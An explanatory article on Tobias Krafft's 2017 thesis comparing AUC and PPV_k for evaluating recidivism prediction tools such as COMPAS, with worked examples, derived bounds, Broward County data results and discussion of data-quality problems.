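# Tobias Krafft's research on quality measures for recidivism prediction classifiers

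## The 2017 thesis and the measures it compares

Recidivism prediction tools estimate how likely a person accused or convicted of a crime is to commit another one. American authorities use them in decisions including pretrial release, probation and parole. In 2017 Tobias Krafft, a computer scientist at TU Kaiserslautern in Germany, examined how the people who build and test such tools measure their quality. They mostly rely on the AUC, which measures how well a tool ranks people who later reoffend above people who do not. Krafft compared it with a less common measure, PPV_k, which is the share of actual reoffenders among the people at the top of the ranking. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and he calculated mathematically how far they can differ, reporting gaps of up to 0.75. In data on COMPAS, a commercial American tool, the AUC for new violent offences was 0.68 and the PPV_k was 0.20.

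The study is Krafft's master's thesis, *Qualitätsmaße binärer Klassifikatoren im Bereich kriminalprognostischer Instrumente der vierten Generation* (roughly, "Quality measures of binary classifiers for fourth-generation crime prediction instruments"). Krafft submitted it on 12 May 2017. Its examiners were Katharina Zweig, who leads the Algorithm Accountability Lab at Kaiserslautern, and Nicholas Diakopoulos, a scholar of algorithmic accountability. The German text has been on the preprint server arXiv since April 2018.

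Krafft's doctoral dissertation, *Black-Box Analysis of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2024), is a different work. Zweig supervised the dissertation, which is in English and covers how to examine decision-making software from outside. The university, by then part of RPTU Kaiserslautern-Landau, accepted it on 9 October 2024. The Algorithm Accountability Lab's *Dissertations* page accordingly lists the 2024 title under Krafft's name and leaves out the recidivism study.

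The master's thesis won first prize in the 2017 student award of FIfF, a German association of computer scientists for peace and social responsibility. The four-member jury was unanimous, according to Hügel (2017), in *Laudatio für den 1. Preis*, the speech given at the ceremony. It praised the interdisciplinary approach and the importance of the results for public debate, and grumbled a little about the loose use of the word "algorithm" for whole software systems. The jury also took the results as confirmation that fully automated decisions in criminal justice are hardly defensible. That goes further than Krafft did. The thesis argues against the AUC as the *only* measure of quality, which is a narrower claim. (FIfF planned to dedicate the award to the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum in future, as Hügel (2017), in *FIfF-Studienpreis 2017*, told the same audience, so the prize may also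 appear under Weizenbaum's name.)

### Why a German student studied American courts

The United States had about 2.15 million people in prison when Krafft wrote, and the cost was pushing its justice system towards probation instead of custody. Probation requires somebody to judge who is safe to release. Krafft reported in *Qualitätsmaße algorithmischer Entscheidungssysteme in der Kriminalprognostik*, a 2018 summary of the thesis, that every US state used risk assessment tools in some part of its justice system. According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* by ProPublica, the American investigative newsroom whose data Krafft later used, there were dozens of these tools. Some states had built their own, and two commercial products led the national market.

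German courts did not use recidivism classifiers. German law requires an individual assessment, so for certain decisions courts must consider an expert's report on the offender. Krafft suspected that this could soon change, because judges and experts are short of time and vendors can promise efficiency and supposed objectivity. He wrote the thesis to give the discussion a scientific basis before any such tool arrived.

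An older worry about predictions of dangerousness is that people wrongly detained as dangerous seldom get a chance to show that they are not. Krafft recounts a rare exception. In 1966, for procedural reasons, New York State had to release Johnnie Baxstrom and 967 other offenders it had classed as dangerous. After four years of freedom, only 14.2 per cent had reoffended, and 2.5 per cent had committed serious violent offences. Most of the predictions, which were made without a computer, had been wrong.

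### COMPAS

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, later renamed equivant, began developing it in 1998. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) describes it as a "fourth generation" instrument. Criminologists sort prediction tools into generations. The earliest were checklists of fixed facts from an offender's file. Later ones added circumstances that can change, such as attitudes and social ties. The fourth generation combines risk scores with recommendations on treatment and supervision.

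The software uses 137 questions, which defendants answer themselves or officials fill in from criminal records, as ProPublica reported in 2016. It computes a raw score for each kind of risk from the answers, using a formula that is a trade secret. The scores relevant here are on the general scale, which covers any new offence, and the violent scale, which covers new violent offences.

According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a 2018 reply to an academic critique, most of the 137 items concern a person's needs, such as help with addiction or housing, and only six inputs go into the risk assessment. Outsiders cannot easily check this while the formula is secret. The number of inputs does not matter for Krafft's comparison, because the AUC and PPV_k require only the scores and a record of who later reoffended.

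Since a raw score has no obvious scale, Northpointe converts it into a decile from 1 to 10. In the version Krafft describes, the company took a norm group of 7,381 people, sorted them by raw score and cut the list into ten equal parts. A new defendant's decile is the number of the part that his or her raw score falls into. Deciles 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

A decile is therefore a rank, but it is easy to misread as a probability, for example by taking decile 8 to mean an 80 per cent chance of reoffending. In an example from the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS*, a score of 4 means that 60 per cent of the norm group look riskier on that scale and 30 per cent look less risky. Each agency chooses its norm group, so the same raw score can produce different deciles at different agencies.

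COMPAS was already the subject of a public dispute when Krafft began studying it. ProPublica had found that its errors fell unequally on black and white defendants, and Northpointe had defended it using a different measure of fairness. Krafft asked the more basic question of how to tell whether its predictions are any good.

### From a score to a yes or no

Krafft treats COMPAS as a binary classifier, a procedure that divides people into two classes. The definition in the thesis has three working parts:

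1. A scoring function *f* gives every person in a set of *n* people a number of zero or more. A higher number means a stronger indication that the person belongs to class 1, here the future reoffenders.
2. A sorting function puts all *n* people in order, highest score first, and gives each of them a separate place in the list.
3. A threshold τ cuts the list in two. The people at or above it go into class 1, "high risk", and everyone below it into class 2, "low risk".

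COMPAS supplies only the score and the order. It does not predict whether a given defendant will reoffend, as the online tutorial *Predicting Crime* points out, and it becomes a binary classifier only once somebody picks a threshold. Krafft argues that courts in effect do pick one, because a judge must either grant or refuse probation. He expects judges to group low and medium risk together, separate from high risk, which puts the threshold between deciles 7 and 8. ProPublica put it between 4 and 5, so the same scores can yield two quite different classifiers.

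To grade a classifier, an evaluator needs past cases in which the outcome is already known. Krafft illustrates this with seven people, three of whom reoffended and four of whom did not. Write R for a reoffender and N for a non-reoffender. One order that fits the figures in the thesis, from highest score to lowest, is

**R N R N N N R**

Suppose the threshold falls after the third place, so that the classifier flags three people as high risk. Every person then falls under one of four outcomes:

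- True positive (TP): flagged, and reoffended. There are two, in places 1 and 3.
- False positive (FP): flagged, and did not reoffend. There is one, in place 2.
- False negative (FN): not flagged, but reoffended. There is one, in place 7.
- True negative (TN): not flagged, and did not reoffend. There are three, in places 4 to 6.

The standard measures are fractions of these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning | Example |
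|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / n | Share of all people in the right class | 5/7 |
| Sensitivity, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of reoffenders whom the classifier flags | 2/3 |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | Share of non-reoffenders whom it does not flag | 3/4 |
| Precision, or PPV | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flagged people who reoffend | 2/3 |
| F1 score | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2/3 |

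(The thesis gives FP / (TN + FP), which is the false positive rate, under the name of specificity, although its account of the AUC uses the correct relation between the two.)

Several of these quantities have two names because different fields arrived at them separately. Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value are the terms of medical testing. Precision and recall come from information retrieval, the study of search, where the question is how many of the returned documents are relevant and how many of the relevant documents the search returned. The F1 score belongs to the same field and goes back to a more general formula that C. J. van Rijsbergen published in 1979:

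F = 1 / (α / precision + (1 − α) / recall)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. The formula gives precision at α = 1, recall at α = 0, and F1 at α = 0.5.

Accuracy is a poor guide when one class is much larger than the other. If 9 people in 100 go on to commit a violent offence, a classifier that flags nobody is right 91 times out of 100, even though it identifies none of the reoffenders. The other measures avoid this problem by dividing by the size of one group, such as the reoffenders or the people flagged, rather than by the whole population.

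Sensitivity and specificity still depend on the threshold. Moving the cut in the example down to the last place would raise sensitivity to 1 and lower specificity to 0, because the classifier would flag everyone. Anyone comparing two tools with a single number has to account for this, and the AUC and PPV_k do so in different ways.

### AUC

The AUC, or "area under the curve", covers every possible threshold. The curve is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. To draw it, an evaluator moves the threshold down the list one person at a time and at each step plots the sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false positive rate (1 minus specificity) on the horizontal axis. Each reoffender moves the curve up, and each non-reoffender moves it to the right.

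In the seven-person example, each step up is 1/3 long and each step to the right is 1/4 long. The curve starts at the bottom left corner, rises to 1/3, moves right by 1/4, rises to 2/3, moves right by 3/4 and rises to 1. The area beneath it is 1/4 × 1/3 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 7/12, or about 0.58.

The same number has a second meaning that does without the curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. With k1 reoffenders and k2 non-reoffenders there are k1 × k2 ways to pair one of each, so

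AUC = number of pairs in the right order / (k1 × k2)

The example has 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. The reoffender in first place stands ahead of all four non-reoffenders, the one in third place ahead of three, and the one in last place ahead of none. That makes 7 correct pairs out of 12, the same 7/12 as before. (If two people have equal scores, the usual convention counts their pair as half right. Krafft's definition leaves no room for ties, because it gives each person a separate place.)

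An AUC of 1 means that every reoffender ranks above every non-reoffender, while random ordering gives 0.5 on average. An AUC well below 0.5 is a sign that the tool has the classes reversed, and swapping the labels would make it a good one. Krafft explains that a typical AUC of 0.72 means that a system presented with one person who will reoffend and one who will not picks out the future reoffender 72 per cent of the time.

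### PPV_k

PPV_k uses a single threshold and fixes it by a rule. The evaluator counts the reoffenders in the data, sets k equal to that count, k1, and looks only at the k people with the highest scores:

PPV_k = number of reoffenders among the top k / k, with k = k1

In the example, k is 3 and two of the first three people are reoffenders, so PPV_3 = 2/3. Krafft took the method from network analysis, where researchers use it to evaluate predictions about which members of a network are linked.

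PPV_k is calculated at k = k1, the number of reoffenders, because only then can a classifier get everybody right, which gives a PPV_k of 1. With a smaller k, even a perfect classifier would miss some reoffenders, and with a larger k it would flag some people who never reoffend.

Precision and recall are also equal at this cut. The number of people flagged, TP + FP, and the number of reoffenders, TP + FN, are both k1, so there are as many false positives as false negatives. Precision and recall are therefore both TP / k1, and so is the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean. This is why 2/3 appears three times in the table above.

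For a random ordering, PPV_k on average equals the base rate, the share of reoffenders in the data, which is 3/7 (about 0.43) in the example. A PPV_k value therefore means little without the base rate, whereas the AUC averages 0.5 for a random ordering in every population. PPV_k also cannot be computed until the follow-up period is over, because k1 is unknown until then. An evaluator can compute it from old records, but a judge with a new defendant can only guess where the cut should lie.

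Reordering people within the top k, or within the rest of the list, can change the AUC but not PPV_k. For example, if the reoffender in last place moves up to fourth, the list becomes R N R R N N N and the AUC rises from 7/12 to 10/12. PPV_3 stays at 2/3 because the classifier still flags the same three people.

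## Why a high AUC can hide poor predictions

The AUC is based on comparing one reoffender with one non-reoffender. Psychologists call this kind of comparison a two-alternative forced choice. David Green and John Swets used it in the 1960s to study how well people detect signals in noise. A listener hears two intervals, knows that one contains a tone, and has to say which. The AUC suits that experiment well, but Krafft objects that judges rarely have to choose between two offenders knowing that exactly one will reoffend.

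For a judge deciding whether to detain a defendant, the share of people with similarly high scores who reoffend is more useful than the AUC. PPV_k gives that share for the top of the ranking, whereas the AUC also rises when a tool correctly sorts people further down, even if a court would have released all of them anyway.

In the thesis abstract, Krafft makes a stronger claim, that PPV_k "models the decision of judges much better than the AUC". Krafft argues for this but did not study any judges. In the 2018 summary, Krafft writes that judges "probably" follow an inner scale and refuse probation above some point on it. That is plausible, but PPV_k requires more than an inner scale. Judges see defendants one at a time, not as a ranked list, and Krafft concedes that hardly any judge could state the local reoffending rate, which fluctuates. So the argument supports the PPV in general better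 than it supports PPV_k.

### What counts as a good AUC

Researchers first used the AUC to evaluate recidivism predictions in 1977. In a 2007 report for Washington State, Barnoski and Drake called it the best measure for this purpose. Krafft found that the field also accepted rather low values. In a 2012 evaluation of COMPAS in New York State, Lansing described 0.65 to 0.75 as an acceptable range in criminal justice studies. Reproductive medicine used a stricter scale in a 2009 review by Leushuis and colleagues, who called an AUC of 0.50 to 0.70 poor, 0.70 to 0.80 fair and 0.80 to 0.90 good. An AUC of 0.68 would therefore be acceptable in a tool used to decide about someone's liberty, even though it would be considered poor for predicting a pregnancy. Krafft could find no reason for the difference.

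The contrast is a little less stark than it looks. It relies on a single medical source, and another study that Krafft quotes, by Endrass and colleagues on sex offenders in Switzerland, described AUCs of 0.70 to 0.80 as satisfactory to good, which is not far from the medical scale. More fundamentally, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that no AUC value marks a model as useful, because the AUC ignores the harm that each kind of error does. If they are right, raising the minimum AUC in criminal justice to 0.80 would not settle whether a tool is fit for use.

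### How far apart the two measures can be

Krafft asks how much the AUC can vary while PPV_k stays fixed. If PPV_k is *a* and the ranking is split after place k1, the top part contains *a* × k1 reoffenders and (1 − *a*) × k1 non-reoffenders. The bottom part contains the remaining (1 − *a*) × k1 reoffenders and k2 − (1 − *a*) × k1 non-reoffenders.

The AUC counts pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender, and the split determines many of them:

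- If the reoffender is in the top part and the non-reoffender in the bottom part, the pair is always in the right order. There are *a* × k1 × (k2 − (1 − *a*) × k1) such pairs.
- If the reoffender is in the bottom part and the non-reoffender in the top part, the pair is always in the wrong order. There are ((1 − *a*) × k1)² such pairs.
- If both are in the same part, the pair can be either right or wrong, and its order has no effect on PPV_k.

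For the highest possible AUC, put the reoffenders first within each part. Only the pairs that are always wrong remain wrong. Dividing their number by the total, k1 × k2, and subtracting the result from 1 gives

AUC_max = 1 − (1 − *a*)² × k1/k2

For the lowest possible AUC, put the reoffenders last within each part. Now only the pairs that are always right remain right, so

AUC_min = *a* × (1 − (1 − *a*) × k1/k2)

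Krafft assumes here that there are no more reoffenders than non-reoffenders (k1 ≤ k2). If there are more, an evaluator can reverse the list and treat the non-reoffenders as the class to find. Reversing the list leaves the AUC unchanged but changes a PPV_k of *a* to 1 − (1 − *a*) × k1/k2. In the seven-person example from the previous section, the same ranking has a PPV_k of 2/3 for finding reoffenders and 3/4 for finding non-reoffenders.

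That example is small enough to list every case:

| Reoffenders in the top three | PPV_3 | Lowest AUC | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/12 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/12 | 8/12 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 6/12 | 11/12 |
| 3 | 1 | 12/12 | 12/12 |

With two reoffenders in the top three, the AUC can range from 1/2 (N R R N N N R) to 11/12 (R R N R N N N). By AUC, the first tool is no better than chance and the second is excellent, yet both flag two reoffenders and one non-reoffender.

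A buyer usually has the opposite problem, since vendors advertise the AUC and the buyer wants to know what PPV_k it implies. The table can be read in that direction too. The example's actual AUC of 7/12 fits within the second and third rows, so PPV_3 must be 1/3 or 2/3. Krafft's procedure for larger datasets works in the same way. It computes the lowest and highest AUC for each possible number of reoffenders in the top k, then searches the two lists for the given AUC. Solving the formulas for *a* is quicker. For an AUC of *b*, and writing *r* for k1/k2,

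lowest PPV_k = 1 − √((1 − *b*) / *r*), or 0 if this is negative

highest PPV_k = (√((1 − *r*)² + 4*rb*) − (1 − *r*)) / 2*r*

At an AUC of 0.75, PPV_k can be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.87 if the two classes are equally large, and from 0 to 0.79 if there are four non-reoffenders for every reoffender. In a real dataset, PPV_k moves in steps of 1/k1, so the attainable range may be slightly narrower.

### The gap of 0.75

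The largest gap Krafft reports between AUC and PPV_k occurs when PPV_k is 0. For example, a tool might rank 100 people, 20 of whom reoffend, by placing 20 non-reoffenders first, then all 20 reoffenders, then the other 60 non-reoffenders. Every reoffender ranks above 60 of the 80 non-reoffenders, so the AUC is 0.75. But PPV_k is 0, because none of the top 20 people reoffends. A court that detained those 20 would detain only non-reoffenders, even though the tool's AUC is within the range that criminal justice studies accept.

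The figure of 0.75 applies only to the 1:4 ratio. When PPV_k is 0, the highest possible AUC is 1 − k1/k2, so the gap between the two measures can be just as large. That maximum is 0.89 at a ratio of 1:9 and 0.99 at 1:99, and it approaches 1 as reoffenders become rarer. With equal classes, the gap cannot exceed 0.25, whatever the value of PPV_k.

PPV_k can exceed the AUC by at most a quarter of k1/k2, which is about 0.06 at a ratio of 1:4. A classifier with a high PPV_k must therefore also have a fairly high AUC, but when reoffenders are rare, a classifier with a high AUC can still have a low PPV_k.

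The formulas give the limits of what is possible, but Krafft says they do not show how real tools are distributed between those limits. To have an AUC of 0.75 and a PPV_k of 0, a tool would need a strange ranking that places a block of non-reoffenders above every reoffender and then sorts everyone else perfectly. If the scores of reoffenders and non-reoffenders instead follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, a common textbook assumption, an AUC of 0.75 with 20 per cent reoffending gives a PPV_k of about 0.45 rather than 0. More than half of the people flagged would still not reoffend.

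### Does the AUC mislead when reoffenders are rare?

The argument for the AUC is that it doesn't depend on the population or the threshold. Krafft takes this argument from a 1997 paper by Andrew Bradley, who recommended the AUC for anyone who needs a single number. A developer comparing several tools may not know where courts will set the threshold, or how many defendants will reoffend in the places that buy them. PPV_k is hard to use for such comparisons because a value of 0.40 is impressive where 5 per cent of people reoffend but worse than chance where half do.

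Krafft's criticism is part of an ongoing debate about rare events, mostly in medicine and biology. The usual alternative to the AUC in that debate is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. Like PPV_k, the AUPRC depends on the base rate and gives most weight to the top of the ranking.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, defended the AUC with simulations. They created classifiers of three different strengths and tested each on 10,000 cases, with positives and negatives in ratios of 1:1, 1:9 and 1:99. They repeated every test 1,000 times. The typical AUC of each classifier stayed the same across the ratios, while the AUPRC changed drastically. The reason is visible in the formula for the PPV:

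PPV = sensitivity / (sensitivity + false positive rate × k2/k1)

The PPV combines the two coordinates of the ROC curve with the class ratio, so it falls when positives become rarer, even if the classifier is exactly as good at telling the classes apart. At one and the same point on the curve, Richardson and colleagues found a PPV of 0.87 at a ratio of 1:9 and 0.39 at 1:99. In their view the AUC does not hide anything here, since anyone who knows the class ratio can work out the PPV from the curve. (From the curve, that is. A vendor who publishes only the area has not supplied enough to do it.)

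The AUC stays constant only if the additional negatives resemble the existing ones. When Richardson and colleagues added only very low-scoring negatives, the AUC rose and the AUPRC did not change. In the seven-person list, adding six non-reoffenders at the bottom likewise raises the AUC from 7/12 (0.58) to 25/30 (0.83), while PPV_3 stays at 2/3. Richardson and colleagues regard such a rise as correct, because the task has become easier. For a court, however, it matters whether a tool's AUC comes from difficult cases or from people whom no judge would have considered detaining.

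In *ESR Essentials* (2025), a set of recommendations for radiologists, Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues warn that the AUC can be "misleadingly high" when a disease is rare. Their example is software that detects blood clots in the lungs with a sensitivity of 94 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent. In a hospital where 3 per cent of the scanned patients have a clot, 63 per cent of its alarms are false. If half of the patients had a clot, about 5 per cent of the alarms would be false. *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* (2025) uses the AUPRC as its main measure for the same reason.

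A classifier can rank people well and still have a low PPV if the outcome is rare. In *Predicting the uptake of long-term care allowance in Austria* (2026), the model had an AUC of 0.818 for claims within one month and 0.754 for claims within a year. At a threshold that caught 80 per cent of claimants, its PPV was only 0.017 for the month and 0.136 for the year. But only 0.74 per cent of people claimed within the month, against 8.5 per cent within the year. Relative to those base rates, the model improved on chance by a factor of 2.3 for the month and 1.6 for the year. The one-month model is therefore better at ranking people, as its AUC indicates, even though 98 per cent of the people it flags will not claim.

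The disagreement is mainly about how to interpret a high AUC. The AUC accurately measures ranking, but it misleads readers who take it as the reliability of a "high risk" label. Krafft's argument against that interpretation is sound, and a judge is likely to read the AUC that way. The argument does not show that the AUC is defective, and the thesis notes that specialists also criticise the PPV when it is the only measure. Reporting both kinds of measure takes little extra work. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) does so, using the AUC for the overall ranking and a version of the AUPRC for the patients at the top.

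If one measure has to take priority, it is better to choose it by how much harm each kind of error does than by how rare the event is. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, proved that correcting the order of two neighbouring cases in the ranking improves the AUC by the same amount wherever they are, whereas it improves the AUPRC more if they are near the top. They recommend the AUPRC where false positives are especially harmful and fairness between groups is not a concern, and the AUC where missed cases are worse or where several groups must benefit equally.

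Criminal justice has features of both categories. A false positive can deprive someone of their liberty, which favours a measure that concentrates on the highest scores. But defendants belong to groups with different recorded reoffending rates, and McDermott and colleagues showed that selecting models by AUPRC can favour improvements for the group with the higher rate. In their tests on four public datasets, including ProPublica's COMPAS data, the effect was mixed where the groups' rates were similar and grew as the rates diverged. They did not test PPV_k, but it shares the emphasis on high scores that causes the problem.

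PPV_k also ignores how much harm each kind of error does, because it sets the threshold where false positives and false negatives are equal in number. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold should depend on those harms. In their example of surgery for suspected ovarian cancer, operating at a predicted risk of 10 per cent or more means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each cancer treated. A court's threshold implies a similar trade-off between needless detentions and new offences, which neither the AUC nor PPV_k takes into account.

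### Perfect ranking, wrong probabilities

Krafft gives an example in which both the AUC and PPV_k are perfect even though the predicted risks are badly wrong. Suppose a tool assigns a 10 per cent risk to everyone who later reoffends and a 9 per cent risk to everyone who does not. The AUC is 1 because every reoffender ranks above every non-reoffender, and PPV_k is 1 because the top k places contain only reoffenders. But the actual reoffending rates in the two groups are 100 per cent and 0 per cent. A judge who took the predictions at face value would see two groups with almost the same low risk and might well release everyone.

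Both measures miss this because they use only the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues make the same point by dividing every probability from a cancer model by 100. The AUC does not change, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then receive advice against the more extensive operation. To detect such errors, an evaluator has to check calibration separately, by grouping people by predicted risk and comparing each group's predicted risk with the share of its members for whom the event occurred.

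## What the COMPAS data showed

To find out where COMPAS falls between the possible limits, Krafft used records that ProPublica had gathered in Broward County, Florida, and published online. The records cover people whom the county sheriff's office scored in 2013 and 2014, and show whether each person reoffended within two years. Krafft sorted the people by raw score, once for each scale, and calculated both measures.

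| | General scale | Violent scale |
|---|---|---|
| People | 11,777 | 12,526 |
| Reoffenders (k) | 4,262 | 1,085 |
| Base rate | 36.2% | 8.7% |
| AUC | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Reoffenders among the top k | 2,260 | 220 |
| PPV_k | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Possible PPV_k at that AUC | 0.26 to 0.79 | 0 to 0.70 |
| Reoffenders in deciles 8 to 10 | 57.8% | 17.8% |

The general and violent scales differ widely in how many of their highest-scoring people reoffended, which a buyer could not tell from their similar AUCs alone. If a court had detained the 4,262 people with the highest general scores, it would have held 2,260 reoffenders and 2,002 people who did not reoffend, and released another 2,002 reoffenders. If it had detained the 1,085 people with the highest violent scores, it would have held 220 violent reoffenders and 865 people with no new violent offence on record, and released another 865 violent reoffenders.

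Krafft compares these results with a judge who picks people at random. COMPAS raises the judge's hit rate from 36.2 to 53.0 per cent on the general scale, and from 8.7 to 20.3 per cent on the violent scale. Krafft thinks even this comparison overstates the tool's benefit, because an experienced judge should do better than chance. That is probably true, but the thesis has no data on judges' own predictions, so it cannot show how much COMPAS would add to them.

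A judge would probably rely on Northpointe's "high risk" label, which covers deciles 8 to 10. On the general scale, 42 per cent of the people with this label did not reoffend. On the violent scale, 82 per cent committed no new violent offence. The general figure is slightly better than PPV_k and the violent figure slightly worse, presumably because the groups differ in size. The three deciles probably contain fewer than the 36 per cent of defendants that PPV_k covers on the general scale, but more than the 9 per cent it covers on the violent scale.

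### The gap of 0.48

The thesis abstract calls the results "quite alarming" because the AUC and PPV_k differ by 0.48. That is the difference between the rounded values on the violent scale, 0.68 and 0.20. The unrounded difference is 0.473.

Most of this gap has nothing to do with COMPAS. Since a random ranking averages 0.5 on the AUC but only the base rate on PPV_k, chance alone produces a gap of 0.5 − 0.087, or about 0.41, on the violent scale. On the general scale the gap is 0.16, and chance accounts for 0.14 of it. (These figures, and the others in this subsection, are calculations from the thesis's numbers. Krafft compares the hit rates with chance but not the gap.)

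The violent scale has the larger gap, but its PPV_k is about 2.3 times the base rate expected by chance, compared with about 1.5 times for the general scale. This ratio favours rare outcomes, since a perfect tool could reach 11.5 on the violent scale but only 2.8 on the general one. The general scale does better when the results are measured as a share of the distance from chance to perfection, at 26 per cent against 13. Which scale is better therefore depends on the measure, and the 0.48 figure does not show which one is.

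COMPAS shows no sign of the strange orderings that produce the extreme gaps. If its scores follow the two bell curves assumed earlier, the AUC and base rate imply a PPV_k of 0.53 for the general scale and 0.21 for the violent scale. The actual values were 0.53 and 0.20, so someone who knew both the AUC and the base rate could have predicted PPV_k quite closely. Krafft points out that 0.20 is in the lower third of the possible range, but an ordinary ranking of this quality would also fall there.

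Of the 1,085 people whom COMPAS ranked as most likely to commit a violent offence, four in five had no violent reoffence on record, so a court that detained the whole group would have held about four such people for every violent reoffender. The low base rate of violent reoffending explains this, but it does not make the label more reliable for the person who receives it.

### Problems with the records

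Krafft warns that the results concern one tool and one local dataset. The data are all from Florida, although the German abstract mentions Wisconsin, where the authorities also use COMPAS. He also notes that the records do not make clear how the sheriff's office defined reoffending, or whether everyone was at liberty for the full two years, which matters because COMPAS is not designed to predict behaviour in prison.

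ProPublica largely explained how it defined recidivism in its account of its methods. It compiled the outcomes itself from the county clerk's public criminal records. It counted new offences that led to a jail booking, and left out traffic tickets, some breaches of local ordinances and arrests for missing a court date. For violent offences it used the FBI's definition, which covers murder, manslaughter, forcible rape, robbery and aggravated assault.

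ProPublica obtained scores for 18,610 people and kept the 11,757 whom officials had assessed before trial. Krafft's general sample has 20 more people than ProPublica's, and the violent sample has 769 more, but the thesis does not explain why. Krafft may have included people whom officials scored at other stages, or counted some people more than once. The second explanation is plausible because *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports that 688 of the 11,757 had several screening dates. Barenstein, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, did this reanalysis independently of the agency.

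Krafft's samples are also much larger than those in ProPublica's two-year tables, which cover 7,214 people for general reoffending and 6,454 for violent reoffending, and this probably affects the results. ProPublica's criminal records end on 1 April 2016, but the scores run to the end of 2014, so the last people to enter the data had only 15 months of follow-up. ProPublica therefore removed non-reoffenders whom it could not observe for two years outside jail and prison. Barenstein puts the number removed at 3,115 out of 6,858. Krafft counts 7,515 non-reoffenders on the general scale, nearly twice as many as in ProPublica's two-year file, and so must have kept many people with a short follow-up. Some of them may have reoffended after the records ended. If so, the true hit rates are somewhat higher than the thesis reports.

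ProPublica's own file has the opposite fault. Barenstein found that ProPublica had applied the two-year rule only to non-reoffenders. It dropped every non-reoffender screened after 1 April 2014 but kept 998 reoffenders from that period, which raised the reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent.

| | ProPublica's file | Barenstein's correction |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Reoffending rate | 45.1% | 36.2% |
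| PPV of a medium or high score | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| False positive rate | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| Share of reoffenders with a low score | 37.4% | 37.3% |

The AUC hardly changed either, because the 998 extra reoffenders had much the same scores as the others. Anyone who checked only the AUC would have missed the error, which put the PPV off by nine percentage points.

This error does not seem to affect Krafft's general result, since the base rate in the thesis is 36.2 per cent rather than 45.1. The result also fits well with the corrected data, in which 43 per cent of people had a medium or high score and 52 per cent of them reoffended. In the thesis, 53 per cent of the top 36 per cent reoffended.

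The figures for violent reoffending vary more. The base rate is 8.7 per cent in Krafft's sample and 11.4 per cent in ProPublica's table, which has the same follow-up error. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a study of predicting rare violence, uses a smaller file of 4,743 people with a base rate of 17.3 per cent. Barenstein explains that this file leaves out everyone who committed a new non-violent offence, when it should count them as people who did not reoffend violently. Estimates of violent reoffending based on the same county's records can therefore differ by a factor of two. The hit rate varies less. In ProPublica's table, 389 of the 1,986 people with a medium or high violent score committed a new violent offence, which is again about one in five.

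### Arrests, errors and detention

Even a perfectly cleaned file would record arrests rather than offences. The "false positives" in these data are people with no new arrest on record, and some of them may have committed an offence without getting caught. Barenstein adds that it is unclear how the data account for people who left Florida or died, and they may look like non-reoffenders. An arrest also does not prove that someone committed a crime. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) stresses that arrests depend on how and where the police work, and that researchers cannot easily correct for this because nobody observes the true amount of crime.

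The data also contain clerical errors. ProPublica matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found mistakes in 3.75 per cent of a random sample of 400 cases. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, found many defendants with low scores and long criminal histories, and regard this as a sign that such databases are often inconsistent. If COMPAS received the wrong history for someone, that person's score could be wrong even with a good formula. If ProPublica matched a score to the wrong later record, COMPAS would usually look less accurate than it was.

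A more awkward problem is that judges' decisions affect who reoffends. People in custody have little opportunity to reoffend, and judges are more likely to detain those who seem dangerous. If they did so here, the people with high scores would look safer than they would have been if released. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of datasets used in fairness research, notes that the COMPAS data do not clearly indicate who was detained before trial. This makes the problem hard to correct. Krafft's false positives could therefore include some people who would have reoffended if released, but the records do not show how many.

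The data are also an imperfect fit for Krafft's argument about judges. Krafft mostly discusses probation, whereas Broward County uses COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Bao and colleagues point out that two years is too long a period for that decision because it includes arrests after the case has closed. It is a fair period for testing the general score itself, which Northpointe designed to predict a new offence within two years.

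These faults do not all bias the figure in the same direction, so 0.20 is only a rough estimate for COMPAS. Still, the data would have to be missing a great many violent offences for the true figure to be above half.

### Later evidence on accuracy

COMPAS performs within the usual range for tools of its kind. Northpointe advertised it with three studies that found AUCs of 0.68 to 0.71 for general reoffending, and Krafft's 0.69 falls within that range. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a 2021 review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS, whose AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. For nine tools used in sentencing, the range was 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. Including smaller studies widens that range to between 0.42 (worse than chance) and 0.82.

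An older meta-analysis in the same review covered 68 studies from thirteen countries and found an average AUC of 0.66 for general offending and 0.72 for violent offending. By this measure, tools predict violence better than crime overall. But violence is much rarer, so a "high risk of violence" label can still be wrong far more often than a "high risk" label for offending in general.

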